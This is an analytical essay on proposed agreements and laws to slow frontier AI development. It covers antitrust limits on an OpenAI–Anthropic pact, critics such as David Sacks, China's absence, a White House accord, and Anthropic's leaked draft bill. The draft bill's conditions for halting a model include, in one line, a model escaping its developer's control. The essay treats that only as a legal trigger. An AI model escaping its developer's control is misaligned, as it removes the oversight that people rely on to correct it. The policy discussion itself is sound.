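OpenAI can decide on its own not to train a model below 0.70 without breaking competition law, but if it agrees with Anthropic that neither company will train one, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, could apply because rivals would be restricting output or slowing innovation. A law on joint research gives companies only partial protection.

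A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges, but the court would not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful.

There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting the charge. An agreement to slow dangerous AI could similarly become an excuse to delay a costly safeguard or keep out a new competitor.

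Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least make them possible, and has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear that this would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. An exemption limited to safety tests and verified pauses, with a government observer and an expiry date, would address some of that concern, but it would not help a start-up that couldn't afford the required evaluations.

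David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are making excuses. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to "go ahead and pace the frontier", since they were the ones setting it. He is right that each can slow down alone, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed. But he also said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it", while opposing the legal protection such an agreement might need.

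Sacks also questioned METR's independence, saying it was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies. Still, rivals may reasonably object to an evaluator that one of them has recommended. Using several evaluators would make any one organisation's ties matter less.

Personal distrust makes cooperation harder. Musk has sued OpenAI and Altman, and Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "dishonest" in February 2026. Korbak described Altman's promise of employee-like access as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. If Amodei shares that view, he has little reason to rely on Altman's word about a speed limit. But rivals don't have to trust each other if they can check whether the other is complying. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a class of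 missiles and to let each other's inspectors visit their sites.

Investors are another obstacle. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In its IPO filing, Anthropic said that Amodei's essay calling for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This disclaimer protects the company if investors later complain about a delay or the lack of one, but it also gives rivals a reason not to treat the essay as a promise.

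Securities rules may also explain why Anthropic has not matched OpenAI's disclosure. Zvi notes that Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December and that investors could ask why any new figures it published were missing from the filing. But Amodei announced a six-week delay to the company's next pre-training run during that period, so the rules don't prevent every disclosure about its plans. Anthropic's decision after 14 December will be better evidence of whether it wants a shared measure.

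### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out companies that might catch up. Townhall's column on regulatory capture puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right and Meta stayed out, a pause longer than four months could give Meta the lead. Sacks says the two leading companies have claimed their lead is widening, which would let them slow down for longer. By November, on OpenAI's own measure, Microsoft had roughly matched the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already using in July.

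The largest gap in any American agreement is China's absence. Amodei's plan leaves China until the third stage, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. He thinks China is too far behind for a Western slowdown to threaten the West's lead. If he is right, American companies can begin a slowdown without China, but once Chinese developers catch up, continuing it would be safe only if those developers were cautious too.

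Some of the checking would need no permission from the company or the Chinese government. Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, and when they include the base model, anyone can measure how well it predicts a text. This works only after a release, though, and would give no information about a stronger model that the developer kept for itself.

### A voluntary accord and a draft law

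Governments can bring in companies that would not join a private agreement. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised stronger internal controls and independent outside assessments. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord's main achievement is its breadth. Meta and xAI, which had weaker safety policies than Anthropic, accepted the same general promise. But a general promise can lower the standard by which a company judges itself. In November, OpenAI said its new assessments supported its commitments under the accord, as ITPro reported. Zvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge of employee-level access.

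A law could avoid several of these problems. It would apply to companies that refused to cooperate, and if it limited how fast developers could advance AI, they would not need a private deal that competition law might forbid. Amodei makes the first point in his September essay, where he calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to control their pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* replies that only large companies could easily afford to comply.

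The draft bill for which Wiblin criticised Anthropic shows how much depends on the details. The company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft in Congress, after Politico obtained a copy. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and undergo independent evaluation. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes the conditions under which the government could stop a model:

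- The model must pose an imminent risk of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must get a court order, and no other federal agency could halt the model independently.

Critics objected most to combining weak federal power to intervene with the loss of state powers. The government would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge would give the government's view no special weight. Wiblin was unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. The July break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the threshold based on the harm it caused, because it killed nobody and did not cause $1 billion in damage.

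The draft also listed halting a model among the powers states would lose, although a drafting error left that clause without legal effect. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states suing OpenAI had already asked a court to block further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more sympathetic. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other frontier developers had proposed, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer, especially on emergency shutdowns. He also criticised the lack of government licensing for evaluators, in comments collected in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Developers would pay their own evaluators,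 so evaluators could compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The rule against linking an evaluator's pay to its results would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient one next time.

Anthropic's June policy framework said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. Alex Bores, a New York politician, argued that the draft did not meet this standard and was in places weaker than existing state law.

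Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as an early translation of the company's ideas. He said it took the damage threshold from California law and left companies liable for harm they caused. The draft would also let a court stop internal use of a model, which Zvi considered a big improvement. Cimino said courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse.

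Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has particular reason to worry about abuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But this history supports having courts and clear rules more than it supports making one cabinet secretary the only person who can start a case. As an alternative to leaving the power with the states, Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same federal court, so that a judge stays in charge but the federal government doesn't make every decision to start a case.

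Cimino said Anthropic was still working on how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, and was considering how the government might adjust the pace of the whole industry. On 30 November Amodei went further in his second essay. According to Hot Air's hostile but detailed summary, he proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Under his plan, the government could block training, internal use or public release if the risk was unacceptable. These proposals address several of the critics' complaints, but Anthropic has not yet shown whether it would accept them once they were written into a bill.
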